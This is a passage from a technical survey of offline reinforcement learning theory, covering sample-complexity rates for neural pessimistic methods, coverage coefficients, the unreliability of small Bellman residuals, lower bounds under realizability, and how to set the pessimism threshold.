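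Some later theory on related problems still does not treat networks directly. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies data that show the outcome of a whole trajectory but not the reward of each step, so the learner computes the residual with a candidate reward function. Its concentration lemma covers all combinations of policy, reward function and value function at once, but assumes that all three classes are finite and that the value class is approximately complete. Applying such a result to networks requires replacing the number of functions with a covering number, as Cheng and colleagues do, and then working out how large the misfits are for a network of a given size.

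## How the error rate depends on dimension, smoothness and network size

Apart from its √ε term, the bound of Wu and colleagues shrinks like

n^(−ζ*/(d + 2ζ*)), with ζ* = ζ · min(1, ζ).

d is the total number of state and action variables, and ζ is the smoothness of the functions that the networks have to represent. When ζ ≥ 1, ζ* = ζ. The exponent comes from choosing the network size that balances approximation error against sampling error.

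### Balancing the two errors

One way to approximate a smooth function is to divide the unit cube into small cubes of side h and fit a polynomial in each. The error is of order h^ζ and there are h^(−d) small cubes, so using m cubes gives an error of order m^(−ζ/d). A ReLU network of width N has about N² weights per layer, and with the right weights it approximates the function about as well as polynomials on N² small cubes, so its error is of order N^(−2ζ/d).

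The sampling error is of order √(p/n), where p is the number of weights. The depth grows only like log n, so if we ignore logarithms this is N/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives

N = n^(d/(2d + 4ζ)),

and both are then n^(−ζ/(d + 2ζ)).

Halving the error takes 2^(2 + d/ζ) times as much data, so the increase depends on the ratio of dimension d to smoothness ζ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same dependence for online deep Q-learning. With ζ = 2, halving the error takes 2^7 = 128 times as much data when d = 10 and 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15, times as much when d = 100. With a million tuples, the factor n^(−ζ/(d + 2ζ)) falls to 0.14 for d = 10 but only to 0.77 for d = 100.

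Wu and colleagues write that the error decreases exponentially with the number of samples, but their formula gives a polynomial decrease. If the decrease were exponential, adding a fixed number of samples would halve the error each time. Under their formula, each halving requires 128 times as many samples, or far more in high dimensions.

Stone proved in 1982 that, under mild conditions, the best possible rate for the squared error in regression is n^(−2ζ/(d + 2ζ)). The rate of Wu and colleagues is the square root of this whenever ζ is at least 1. This does not prove that their rate is optimal for choosing a policy, which may require less than estimating a whole function. For example, if one dose is clearly better than another everywhere, a rough estimate is enough to choose it. High dimensions are difficult for other methods too. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds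 by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Gao and Han proved that evaluating even a single decision can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

When ζ < 1, the bound is slower than Stone's rate. At ζ = 1/2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 2^42 times the data instead of 2^22. (The paper's formal definition of smoothness excludes ζ < 1 by requiring at least one derivative, although one of its lemmas covers this case.) The slower rate seems avoidable, because it comes from a step in the proof that compares two policies whose action densities differ by δ and lets their expected values differ by δ^ζ, as if each policy chose a single action. If the value function is bounded by V_max, the expected values differ by at most V_max times the total difference between the densities, however rough the function is.

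### The prescribed network

The theorem prescribes a width of order d^(k+1) n^(d/(2d + 4ζ*)) and a depth of order log n, where k is the integer part of the smoothness. The approximation result behind it gives the full formulas:

width = 38 (k+1)² 3^d d^(k+1) N ⌈log₂(8N)⌉,

depth = 21 (k+1)² M ⌈log₂(8M)⌉ + 2d.

N and M are whole numbers that one can choose. The network's error at every point is then at most

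19 B (k+1)² d^(k + max(ζ,1)/2) (NM)^(−2ζ/d),

where B bounds the function and its derivatives.

The theorem's statement does not show the factor 3^d. For d = 10 and k = 1 (which includes ζ = 2, because the paper writes 2 as 1 + 1), the constant in front of N⌈log₂(8N)⌉ is 38 · 4 · 3^10 · 100, or about 9 × 10^8. The smallest network the formulas allow (N = M = 1) has 272 layers with 2.7 billion units each. The theorem guarantees that its error is at most 7,600 B, but a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most B.

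The guarantee improves on the zero network only when NM is above 5 billion. At that size, more than 10^41 tuples are needed to bring the sampling term, which grows with width times depth, below R_max, the largest possible advantage on the objective's scale. Wu and colleagues describe the factor in front of their rate as polynomial in d, which is true of the approximation error but not of the sampling error. The number of weights contains a factor of 9^d, and the sampling error depends on its square root, which contributes a factor of 3^d.

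The factor 3^d comes from requiring accuracy at every point. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of the approximation result that avoids this factor by allowing the network to be inaccurate on a set of arbitrarily small volume. If the data and the policies have bounded densities, such a set hardly affects the averages in the proof, so this weaker version might be enough.

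Wu and colleagues present the bound as guidance for training, but at most it shows how the network's width should grow with the amount of data. For d = 10 and ζ = 2, the network should be about 2.3 times as wide when there is ten times as much data. This growth rate depends on ζ, which nobody knows in practice. With a hundred times as much data, the network should be 6.8 times as wide if ζ is 1 and 3.2 times as wide if ζ is 5. The guidance also assumes that training solves the max-min problem exactly. It gives no reason to prefer a particular width for a given dataset, and the width that balances two upper bounds may not minimize the actual error.

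### What dependence between records costs

For dependent data, the theorem assumes geometric C-mixing, which means that correlations over j steps fall at least as fast as c · exp(−b j^η).

Suppose a patient's state is either stable or unstable and changes with probability 0.1 each day. The correlation between days j apart is 0.8^j, so η = 1 and b is about 0.22. For estimating the share of unstable days, a million daily records are as informative as about 111,000 independent ones. The inequality in the proof gives an effective sample size of only 5,200, and it does not apply below about 690,000 records. Part of the reduction from a million to 5,200 therefore arises because the inequality covers every process with the same mixing rate.

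In the final bound, dependence contributes a factor of (log n)^(1/η), and the networks contribute (log n)². These factors sound harmless, but at d = 10, ζ = 2 and η = 1 the product

(log n)³ · n^(−1/7)

increases until n reaches about 1.3 billion and only then starts to fall. Without the factor for dependence, it would start to fall at about 1.2 million. The rule that 128 times the data halves the error therefore describes only datasets much larger than these.

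### Data that fill only a small part of the space

High dimension is less of a problem if the data lie on a small subset K of the cube. The Minkowski dimension measures the size of such a set. If A(h) is the smallest number of balls of radius h that cover K, the dimension is the limit of log A(h) / log(1/h) as h goes to zero. For a smooth curve, halving the radius doubles the number of balls, so the dimension is 1, even if the curve lies in a 100-dimensional space. The definition also applies to irregular sets such as the Koch snowflake curve, where dividing the radius by 3 multiplies the number of balls by 4, so the dimension is log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26.

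If all states and actions lie in K, Wu and colleagues prove the same bound with d in the exponent replaced by

d_K = O( dim(K) / λ² ),

for any λ between 0 and 1, at the price of an extra factor of order √d / (1 − λ)^(ζ/2). Results of this kind usually project the data onto d_K dimensions, with λ as the distortion of distances that the projection may cause. A value of λ near 1 keeps d_K small but makes the extra factor large.

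Suppose that all 100 recorded variables are smooth functions of three underlying quantities, so that K has dimension 3. With λ = 0.5 and a hidden constant of 1, d_K is 12, and halving the error takes 256 times the data instead of 2^52 times. But the paper does not give the constant. If it were 10, d_K would be 120, more than the original 100, and the theorem would not improve the rate.

The assumption also fails easily. Independent measurement noise in each of the 100 variables, however small, makes the data fill a region of full dimension. The theory gives every policy a density over actions, so each continuous action variable adds a full dimension, and only the states can have a simpler structure.

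Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, prove a sharper result for smooth surfaces. They estimate the value of a given policy by fitted Q-evaluation with convolutional networks, in problems with H steps. If the state-action pairs lie on a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space, and K now stands for the number of records per step, the error is of order

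κ H² K^(−α/(2α + d)),

where α is the smoothness and κ measures how far the policy's visits differ from the data. The exponent contains d itself rather than an unknown multiple of it, because a manifold is nearly flat at small scales. The proof covers it with small patches and maps each patch to a d-dimensional cube, which is impossible for a fractal.

Their example is a simulated two-legged walker. An image of it may have 200 × 300 pixels, but the simulator describes its state with 24 numbers. If d counts only the state (d = 24) and α = 2, halving the error takes 2^14 = 16,384 times as much data. That is a lot, but far less than if the exponent depended on the 60,000 pixels. The number of pixels, D, still affects the constant through D^(3α/(2α + d)), which is about 11 here. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (Xu, Ji and Chen, 2023) extends the use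 of intrinsic dimension from evaluating a policy to optimising one.

### Functions built from simple parts

The bound can also avoid depending on d when the functions, rather than the data, have a suitable structure. Wu and colleagues assume that each value function and policy density is a chain of steps. Each component of a step applies a smooth function to a few linear combinations of the previous step's outputs. Their bound then replaces d with d_*, the largest number of combinations that any component uses. It also uses a new smoothness ζ*. For each step, multiply its smoothness by min(1, ζ_l) for every later step l; ζ* is the smallest of these products, multiplied by the earlier factor min(1, ζ). Later steps with smoothness below 1 reduce these products because they can magnify the errors of earlier steps.

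Their example is the additive model

f(x) = g₁(x₁, x₂) + g₂(x₃, x₄) + …,

in which each part depends on two variables. However, they count the final sum as a function of all the parts at once. By their own definition, d_* would then be half the number of inputs, and with 100 inputs it would be 50. The example is easy to repair, because the definition allows linear combinations at no cost. The last step can add up the parts linearly and then apply the identity to the single result. This makes d_* equal to 2, and with ζ = 2, halving the error takes only 8 times the data.

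Value functions inherit this structure only if the environment has it. If pairs of variables evolved independently and the reward were a sum over pairs, the value of a fixed treatment would be additive. But if the policy chooses a dose based on all the variables, the pairs are no longer independent. Completeness makes the requirement stricter, because the Bellman operator has to map every network in the class, including those that are not additive, to a function of the required form.

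Other kinds of structure can also lower the dimension that the error rate depends on. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) studies processes that repeat a cycle of stages and fits a separate value function for each stage. Its rate depends on the dimension of the largest stage instead of the total over all stages. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) uses some online data to correct an existing value estimate. Its rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the estimate's error, and this error may be simple even if the value function is not.

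### Rates in other neural analyses

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, analyse fitted Q-iteration without pessimism. They measure smoothness in Besov spaces, which include functions that are smooth in most places but have isolated spikes. For independent data, learning a policy within ε of the best (ε here is the permitted loss, not the threshold) takes

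n = Õ( H^(4 + 4d/α) κ^(1 + d/α) ε^(−2 − 2d/α) )

samples, where H = 1/(1 − γ), κ bounds the density ratio for every possible policy, and Õ hides logarithms. Evaluating a given policy takes H^(2 + 2d/α) instead of H^(4 + 4d/α).

The theorem requires at least α > d/2, so it does not cover smoothness 2 in ten dimensions. At α = 6 and d = 10, halving the error takes about 40 times the data, compared with 13 times under the rate of Wu and colleagues. The difference arises because the algorithm reuses the same records in every round, so each round's regression targets depend on the data used to fit them. The proof therefore bounds the error for all possible targets at once. An earlier analysis avoided this dependence by giving each round its own share of the data, which improves the exponent but leaves fewer records per round. A long horizon also weakens the guarantee, since the factor in H alone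 is about 10^21 at γ = 0.99.

The coverage assumption is a more basic problem. A greedy policy picks a single action in each state. If the recorded actions follow a density, the probability that any of them matches the greedy action is zero, so the density ratio is infinite. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026) point out in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* that no data distribution can cover all policies when actions are continuous, and that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues nevertheless assume such coverage.

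Haußmann and colleagues instead average over a small window of actions around the greedy one. A wider window contains more data but blurs the differences between actions. They assume that the value class is complete and much simpler than the class of all smooth functions. They also assume that an algorithm collects the data while it learns, with some exploration everywhere. When the next state has a bounded density, the loss is of order N^(−β/(d_A + 2β)), where N is the number of transitions and d_A the number of action variables. The exponent β, which is at most 2, measures how smooth the residuals are in the action. With deterministic dynamics, restarts from random states and residuals of bounded slope, the loss is of order N^(−1/(d_S + d_A + 2)), where d_S is the number of state variables. They prove that no learner can improve on these exponents under the same conditions. Continuous actions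 therefore slow learning down even if the value functions are easy to learn.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) remove the completeness assumption in *Offline Deep Q⋆ Estimation with Diffusion Models*. They first train diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the rewards and next states in the data. They can then draw as many simulated next states as they like for each recorded state-action pair, which lets them estimate the squared residual without a helper function. The network only has to approximate Q⋆, the value function of the best policy.

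However, the learner must estimate the whole distribution of the next state. This distribution depends on both the current and the next state, so the state dimension d_S counts twice. With ñ records in total, the error in Q⋆ is of order ñ^(−α/(2d_S + d_A + 2α)). The lower bound for any method has d_S in place of 2d_S, so a faster rate may be possible. The method also needs data that cover the optimal policy and smooth transition densities, which excludes deterministic dynamics.

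The table applies these rates to a problem with eight state variables, two action variables and smoothness 2, ignoring logarithms.

| Analysis | Error that it bounds | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | pessimistic objective, without the √ε term | 128 times |
| Ji and colleagues, no low-dimensional structure | value of a given policy | 128 times |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | return of the learned policy | not covered |
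| Chen and colleagues | Q⋆, all records counted | 2,048 times |
| Haußmann and colleagues, random transitions | return of the learned policy, simple value class | 8 times |
| Haußmann and colleagues, deterministic transitions | the same, using only bounded slopes | 4,096 times |

The rows bound different errors under different assumptions, so they can't be used to rank the algorithms. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) avoids the curse of dimensionality, but its result is about how large a network must be to represent a solution, not how many records a learner needs to find it.

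## Coverage and misspecification: errors that more data does not remove

Collecting more tuples from the same source makes the estimated residual more accurate. But it does not add data on treatments that the clinicians never give, and it does not enable a function class to represent functions outside it. In the guarantees, the missing treatments affect the coverage coefficient, and the limits of the function class appear as a misspecification error.

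### Three ways to measure coverage

The concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio between the occupancy d^π and the data distribution μ, ignores what the functions in F look like. Jiang and Xie describe two tighter replacements:

C_sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[(f − T^π f)²] / E_μ[(f − T^π f)²],

C_avg = max over f in F of (E_{d^π}[f − T^π f])² / E_μ[(f − T^π f)²].

C_sq is the residual-transfer coefficient from μ to d^π. The mean-residual coefficient, C_avg, averages the residual before squaring it. This is enough to bound the error in the return, because the telescoping identity contains only the average residual. The coefficients satisfy C_avg ≤ C_sq ≤ C.

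Suppose a value is linear in the dose x, measured relative to the usual dose, so the features are (1, x). The clinicians always give the usual dose, so the data contain only the feature vector (1, 0). The policy gives a high dose (x = 1) and a low dose (x = −1) equally often, so it visits (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the class is complete, every residual is also linear, of the form u₁ + u₂x.

The density ratio is infinite because the policy's doses never occur in the data. The squared residual is u₁² on the data and u₁² + u₂² under the policy, so C_sq is also infinite, because u₂ can be arbitrarily large without changing the squared residual on the data. But the average residual under the policy is u₁, since the u₂ terms cancel, so C_avg is u₁²/u₁² = 1. The data therefore determine this policy's return as precisely as data collected by the policy itself would.

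They do so only because of the linear model. If the true value of a dose were 1 − x², the policy would earn 0, but a linear model fitted at x = 0 would predict 1. More records of the usual dose would not reveal the error. The data also contain no information about the slope. For a policy that always gives the high dose, all three coefficients are infinite.

C_sq can be finite when C is not. If half the records have x = 0 and half have x = 0.5, a policy that always gives x = 1 has an infinite density ratio, but C_sq and C_avg both equal 10. The residual at x = 1 is twice the residual at 0.5 minus the residual at 0, so its square is at most 10 times the mean squared residual on the data.

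A finite C_avg guarantees an accurate return but not an accurate value function. Jiang and Xie point out that for f to have the right shape on a distribution, the residual-transfer coefficient must be finite for trajectories that start from that distribution. Methods that subtract a penalty at each state and action, such as PEVI, also need more than a finite C_avg. In the high-and-low-dose example, PEVI's penalty is unbounded because it averages the uncertainty of each visited dose separately, whereas the version space has a finite bound.

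For neural networks, nobody can compute C_sq or C_avg, since both depend on the unknown T^π and d^π. These coefficients explain how a guarantee can hold despite missing actions, but a practitioner can't use them to check whether it does.

### Covering every policy or only one

Fitted Q-iteration shows why some methods need data that cover every policy. Let T be the Bellman operator with a maximum over next actions, π_f the greedy policy of the learned f, and π* the best policy. Then

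(1 − γ)(J(π*) − J(π_f)) ≤ E_{d^{π*}}[T f − f] + E_{d^{π_f}}[f − T f].

The first average requires the data to cover the best policy, which any method would need in some form. The second requires the data to cover the learned policy. Because that policy depends on the noise in the dataset, the analysis has to assume coverage of every greedy policy that F could produce.

Pessimism removes the second requirement because a lower bound on the learned policy's return makes the corresponding average at most zero. The data then needs to cover only the comparator policy.

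| Guarantee | What the data must cover |
|---|---|
| Least-residual estimate for each policy, then the best policy | every policy in Π |
| Fitted Q-iteration | every greedy policy |
| Exact version space | the comparator, in the C_avg sense |
| PSPI | the comparator, in the C_avg sense |
| PEVI with linear features | every feature direction the comparator visits |
| Linear algorithm of Zanette and Wainwright | every policy its updates may pass through |
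| Neural theorem of Wu and colleagues | the learned policy and policies near the benchmark |
| Relative pessimism, compared only with the behaviour policy | nothing beyond the data's own occupancy |

Covering every policy is sometimes possible. Jiang and Xie give the example of low-rank problems, in which each transition probability is the inner product of a d-dimensional vector for (s, a) and another for s′. For any policy class in such a problem, some data distribution keeps C at most d times the number of actions. With d = 10 and 25 actions, this bound is 250, regardless of the number of states. However, someone would have to design that distribution and collect data from it, whereas hospital records come from ordinary care.

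Many practical algorithms instead penalise the log ratio between the learned policy's action probabilities and those of the behaviour policy. This is a weak substitute for coverage because even a strict limit of 1.1 on the ratio at each step allows the product of the ratios to reach 6.7 over 20 steps, and the log penalty stays small even when a single ratio is very large.

### When a small residual hides a large value error

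The theory multiplies the residual by a coverage coefficient. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is a mistake to read a small residual as a sign of an accurate value function.

Even with unlimited data, a small Bellman residual does not guarantee a small value error. The residual at a state-action pair equals the value error there, f − Q^π, minus γ times the expected value error at the next pair, so errors with the same sign largely cancel. They cancel most when the value error is constant, which makes the residual only 1% of the value error at γ = 0.99. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the absolute residual averages 1, the same as the absolute value error. In general, at γ = 0.99, when the absolute residual averages 1 over the policy's own occupancy, the absolute value error can average anything from about 0.5 to 100.

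The second problem is that when transitions are missing from the data, a small Bellman residual does not guarantee a small value error. Suppose state s₀ leads to s₁, all rewards are zero, and the data contain only the step from s₀. Setting f(s₀) = 50 and f(s₁) = 50/γ makes the residual on the data zero, although f(s₀) should be 0. Conversely, setting f(s₀) = 0 and f(s₁) = −50/γ gives a residual of 50 at s₀, even though the value there is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that infinitely many wrong functions have zero residual on the data whenever the policy can reach a missing state-action pair from a recorded one.

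They then tested how much this matters for networks on five simulated robots. The policy to evaluate was a deterministic expert trained with the TD3 algorithm. The behaviour policy was a noisy copy of it. At noise level 0.1, it took a random action with probability 0.1 and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its actions. Because the physics and the expert are deterministic, the one-step error equals the residual, and no helper function is needed. They compared minimising the squared residual directly with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). The table gives results for two robots, with the absolute error in value as a fraction of the expert's average true value.

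| Robot and noise | Direct: squared residual | Direct: value error | FQE: squared residual | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Half-cheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Half-cheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

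On every noisy dataset for all five robots, direct minimisation reached a much smaller residual than FQE but a larger value error. On the half-cheetah, its squared residual fell by a factor of more than 20 when the noise was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, while its value error grew from 36% to 50%.

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method can change. Direct minimisation can shrink the residual by altering f at the expert's next action, where there is no data to constrain it. FQE holds that value fixed while it fits the recorded pair, so its estimate improves from round to round if the network generalises well enough to the expert's actions. FQE's own loss is no better than the residual as a measure of accuracy.

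Without noise, both methods did well, and for a fixed algorithm the residual and the value error were strongly correlated. The theory predicts that the residual is useful here, because C is 1 when the data come from the policy itself.

### How far coverage answers the objection

Minimax methods bound a single number, the return, and do not treat the residual as a value error. Their bound includes the coverage coefficient C, which is infinite in the example with the missing step from s₁. The bound therefore gives no guarantee in that example, so the example does not contradict it.

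When many functions fit the data, direct minimisation returns whichever one the optimiser finds, which may be far too high. A pessimistic method instead keeps them all in the version space and uses the lowest. If values lie between 0 and 100, the score of s₀ is 0, which cannot exceed the true return. This lower bound is valid but useless, because the score would still be 0 if s₁ gave a reward of 1 at every step and the true return were 99.

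The robot data have the same problem at almost every step. The expert picks one action in each state, and the added noise makes every recorded action differ from it, so the density ratio is infinite on all the noisy datasets. A sufficiently flexible network could output any value v(s) at the expert's action in each state s and r + γ v(s′) at each recorded state-action pair, which makes the residual zero. The adversary could then set v to zero, and the expert would score no better than a terrible policy.

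Only a network's inability to change arbitrarily between nearby actions prevents this. In the theory, that limit appears as a finite C_sq, and the experiment suggests that C_sq can be large. At the highest noise level, the humanoid's squared residual of 0.07 would allow an average value error of at most 26 if the coefficient were 1 and γ = 0.99. The measured error was 63% of the expert's average value. If that average were 300, say, the coefficient for trajectories starting from recorded pairs would have to be at least 50.

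This evidence is indirect, because Fujimoto and colleagues measured absolute errors in value on recorded pairs, and some of those errors could cancel in the return. They also tested no pessimistic method. Still, ATAC, which is pessimistic, also learned poor policies when it used only the naive residual loss. The coverage argument therefore answers the objection for the proofs, but for networks it relies on a coefficient that nobody can measure.

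### Why realizability and coverage are not enough

Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that even a small C for every policy is not enough if F is merely realizable.

In the initial state there are two actions. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, but only to those in a secret subset, which the paper calls planted. A planted state leads to X, which pays 1 forever, or to Y, which pays nothing. An unplanted state leads to Z or Y. No policy can reach an unplanted state or Z from the start. There are two kinds of world:

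| | Share planted | Chance of X from planted | Chance of Z from unplanted | Reward at Z | Long-run reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| World B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Action 1 has a long-run reward of 3/8, so it is the right choice in world A and the wrong one in world B. (These figures leave out discounting.) The data contain equally many transitions from each intermediate state, but none from Z. In both worlds, 1/8 of the intermediate transitions lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y, so the totals do not distinguish the two worlds.

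The learner can identify a state as planted if a tuple shows action 2 leading there. To estimate the chance of reaching X, it would need another tuple that starts in that state, and with a huge number of states there will rarely be one. For example, 15 laboratory values with ten levels each give 10^15 states. With 5,000 tuples and γ = 0.99, the proof shows that for any algorithm there is a world of this kind in which the algorithm loses, on average, at least 3 of 100 points of return.

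Realizability holds with just two functions. Rewards at Z are set so that planted and unplanted states have the same value, 1/4 in world A and 1/2 in world B, so neither function depends on which states are planted. The squared-residual constraint fails for this reason. In world B, applying the Bellman operator to f_A, the correct function for world A, gives 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at unplanted ones, while f_A equals 1/4 at both. The residuals are −1/4 and 1/12, which average to zero because one state in four is planted.

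Every helper in F takes the same value on both groups, so the best helper for f_A is f_A itself, and the estimated residual of f_A is zero. Both functions pass every threshold. The pessimistic learner therefore values action 2 at 1/4, chooses action 1, and loses about 12 points out of 100 in world B at γ = 0.99, even with unlimited data.

The known ways around the lower bound each add a condition that the construction violates:

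- Completeness would put the missing helper into the class. But F would then need a function for every possible planted subset, so log |F| would grow in proportion to the number of states.
- Methods with test functions or occupancy weights, including that of Zhan and colleagues in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), need a second class that contains a density ratio or a related function. Here the density ratio is zero on unplanted states, so that class must also list the subsets.
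- A stronger form of coverage requires μ(s′) to be at least a fixed fraction of every transition probability into s′, even from states that no policy reaches. The data would then include Z, and its reward would give away the world.
- With deterministic transitions there is no noise to subtract, and minimising the naive residual works whenever F is realizable and C is finite for all policies.

The robots in the previous experiment satisfied the last of these conditions only in part, as their transitions were deterministic but C was infinite.

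The construction looks artificial because half of the data start in intermediate states, many of which no policy could reach. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage. Leaving the unreachable states out would make the problem easy. They therefore prove a second theorem for data that a mixture of policies could have produced. In place of Z it puts further layers of planted and unplanted states, so that policies reach Z only with a tiny probability. Any algorithm then needs a number of samples of order

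min{ S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)} },

where S is the number of states. For C = 64 the middle term is only 4, and it reaches a million at C = 640. The second theorem therefore says little about policy-generated data with good coverage.

### What a small misfit costs

Completeness rarely holds exactly, so it matters how fast the loss grows with the misfit. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for linear value functions and problems with H steps. They measure misfit by the inherent Bellman error ε_BE, which is defined using the Bellman backup of a linear function of the next step's features. This backup is the expected value of the reward plus the function's maximum over next actions. Up to a factor of 2, ε_BE is the largest error, over all such functions, states and actions, when the backup is approximated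 by the closest linear function of the current features.

This definition involves only greedy policies, but a pessimistic learner must evaluate its intermediate policies. Even when ε_BE is zero, the Bellman operator of a softmax policy can turn a linear function into a non-linear one. Golowich and Moitra instead use perturbed linear policies, which add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the weights and then take the action with the highest value. The derivative of the noise-averaged maximum with respect to the weights is the average feature vector of the chosen action. This derivative is nearly linear in the current features, with an error of order ε_BE/σ, because the maximum is nearly linear in them for all weights.

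Their algorithm alternates two steps:

1. For the current policy, find the linear value functions that predict the lowest return. At each step of the problem, the function may differ from the least-squares fit to its one-step targets, but the sum of squared differences over the data must stay below a threshold. This is a convex problem.
2. Add the resulting weights to the sum of all earlier ones. The next policy is the perturbed linear policy for that sum.

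At the end, the method picks one of the policies at random. Step 1 is a version-space constraint for linear functions, so the method resembles PSPI but runs in polynomial time without a special optimisation oracle.

More noise in the policy costs about σ in return, and less noise raises the misfit ε_BE/σ. The sum is smallest at σ = √ε_BE. The regret against any comparator is then at most of order

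(coverage of the comparator) · poly(d, H) · ( √ε_BE + 1/√n ),

where coverage again means coverage of the average feature vector. The polynomial is large. With d = H = 10, ideal coverage and no hidden constants, ε_BE must fall to about 10^(−11) before the misfit term allows a loss of only 1 out of a possible 10.

The square root is unavoidable under these assumptions. Golowich and Moitra prove that for every algorithm there is a problem with two steps, two features and four actions in which the algorithm's policy has a value lower than that of a well-covered comparator policy by at least a constant times (√ε_BE + 1/√n).

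The idea resembles the dose example. At the second step, the features are close to (1, 1) for one action and (−1, 1) for the other, and the learner can estimate from the data only how the reward depends on the second feature. The comparator chooses between the actions at random, so its average feature vector is (0, 1), which the data cover. In some states, however, the second feature is slightly larger for one of the actions. If the learner always picks that action for its small known advantage, its reward also depends on the unknown coefficient of the first feature, and it can lose a constant amount of reward.

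Choosing at random avoids that risk but gives up the known advantage. The construction therefore includes a ladder of about 1/√ε_BE states, along which the advantage grows in steps of ε_BE until it reaches √ε_BE. Choosing at random loses about √ε_BE at the top of the ladder, while committing to one action is dangerous at the bottom. Neighbouring states are so similar that the learner cannot tell which of them the first step leads to, and any difference in its behaviour between them exposes it to the unknown coefficient. Its behaviour must change by about √ε_BE between some two neighbouring states, which causes a loss of the same order.

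The comparator in this proof is not the best policy, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be proportional to ε_BE when the comparator is the best policy. The loss is proportional to ε_BE when the data cover the whole state space or when learning is online, so the square root results from partial coverage.

### Two different square roots

In the neural bound of Wu and colleagues, ε is a threshold on the squared residual, so the √ε term is on the scale of the residual itself, unlike the similar-looking term in the linear bound. If the misfit is 0.01 at every pair, the squared residual is 0.0001 and √ε contributes 0.01 before the other factors. With ε_BE = 0.01, the linear bound contributes 0.1. Making the misfit a hundred times smaller would reduce the neural term a hundredfold but the linear term only tenfold. As Golowich and Moitra note, the square roots in the main theorem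 of Xie and colleagues are also harmless, because that theorem defines its misfits as mean squares.

The user sets the threshold ε and can lower it as the data grow, down to the level that the networks' misfit requires. ε_BE is a property of the features and the environment, so changing ε does not affect it. The lower bound therefore does not show that Wu and colleagues' √ε term is necessary.

Wu and colleagues get the milder dependence by assuming completeness for every policy that the policy network can represent, not just greedy ones. A general theory that assumed near-completeness only for greedy policies could not avoid the worse square-root dependence, because it would include linear functions as a special case.

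## Setting the tightness of the constraint without online tests

In the theorem for finite classes, ε depends on the number of functions and policies and on the misfit ε_F. For a deep network, the misfit is unknown and the number of functions is too large to give a useful ε. A value network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to 2^3,200,000 functions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 2.2 million. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a million tuples, the formula gives ε ≈ 3 million before adding anything for the policies or the misfit. If values lie between 0 and 100, no squared residual can exceed 10,000, so this constraint excludes no functions.

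### The range of usable thresholds

Suppose the lowest squared Bellman residual that any network can reach for some policy is 0.01, and ε is 0.005. No network satisfies the constraint, so the exact procedure gives the policy an infinite score. Discarding such policies is also unsafe, because the lowest reachable residual differs between policies and may be largest for the best policy.

An ε that is too small to reach is harder to notice in neural training. A common way to enforce a constraint is to keep raising its multiplier λ while the residual is above ε. If no network can reach ε, λ grows without limit, and the predicted return comes to have a negligible effect on the adversary's objective. The value network then only minimises the residual, so the method is no longer pessimistic.

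ε also has an upper limit. Let V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π), and let f(s, a) = V^π(s) for every action a. Applying T^π to f gives Q^π, so the residual of f is V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a), the negative of the advantage of a. If ε is at least the mean squared advantage of the recorded actions, f satisfies the constraint. Since f assigns the same value to every action in a state, the score of π under relative pessimism is at most zero, and the learner gains nothing by moving away from the behaviour policy.

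In the bandit with arms A, B and C, the sample means are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, and the arms make up 30%, 69% and 1% of the data. A constant function equal to the average reward has a squared residual of 0.0028, and any larger ε makes the learner copy the data. If rewards have variance 1, ε must be at least 7.8/n for the true means to satisfy the constraint with 95% probability. With 100,000 records, the usable thresholds run from about 0.00008 to 0.0028. With 1,000 records, the lower limit is 0.0078, which exceeds the upper limit, so no threshold is usable. A network's misfit raises the lower limit further, and more data does not reduce this increase.

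### The penalty weight and how people tune it

A penalty never leaves the version space empty, so a badly chosen β harms the result more gradually. If the network closest to Q^π has a squared residual of 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01β to the adversary's loss. At γ = 0.99, this adds β points, out of a maximum return of 100, to how far the learned policy could fall below the behaviour policy.

β also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the predicted advantage by 10 and the squared residual by 100. To get the same policy, β must be ten times smaller, or ε a hundred times larger. A value that worked on one task therefore says little about the next.

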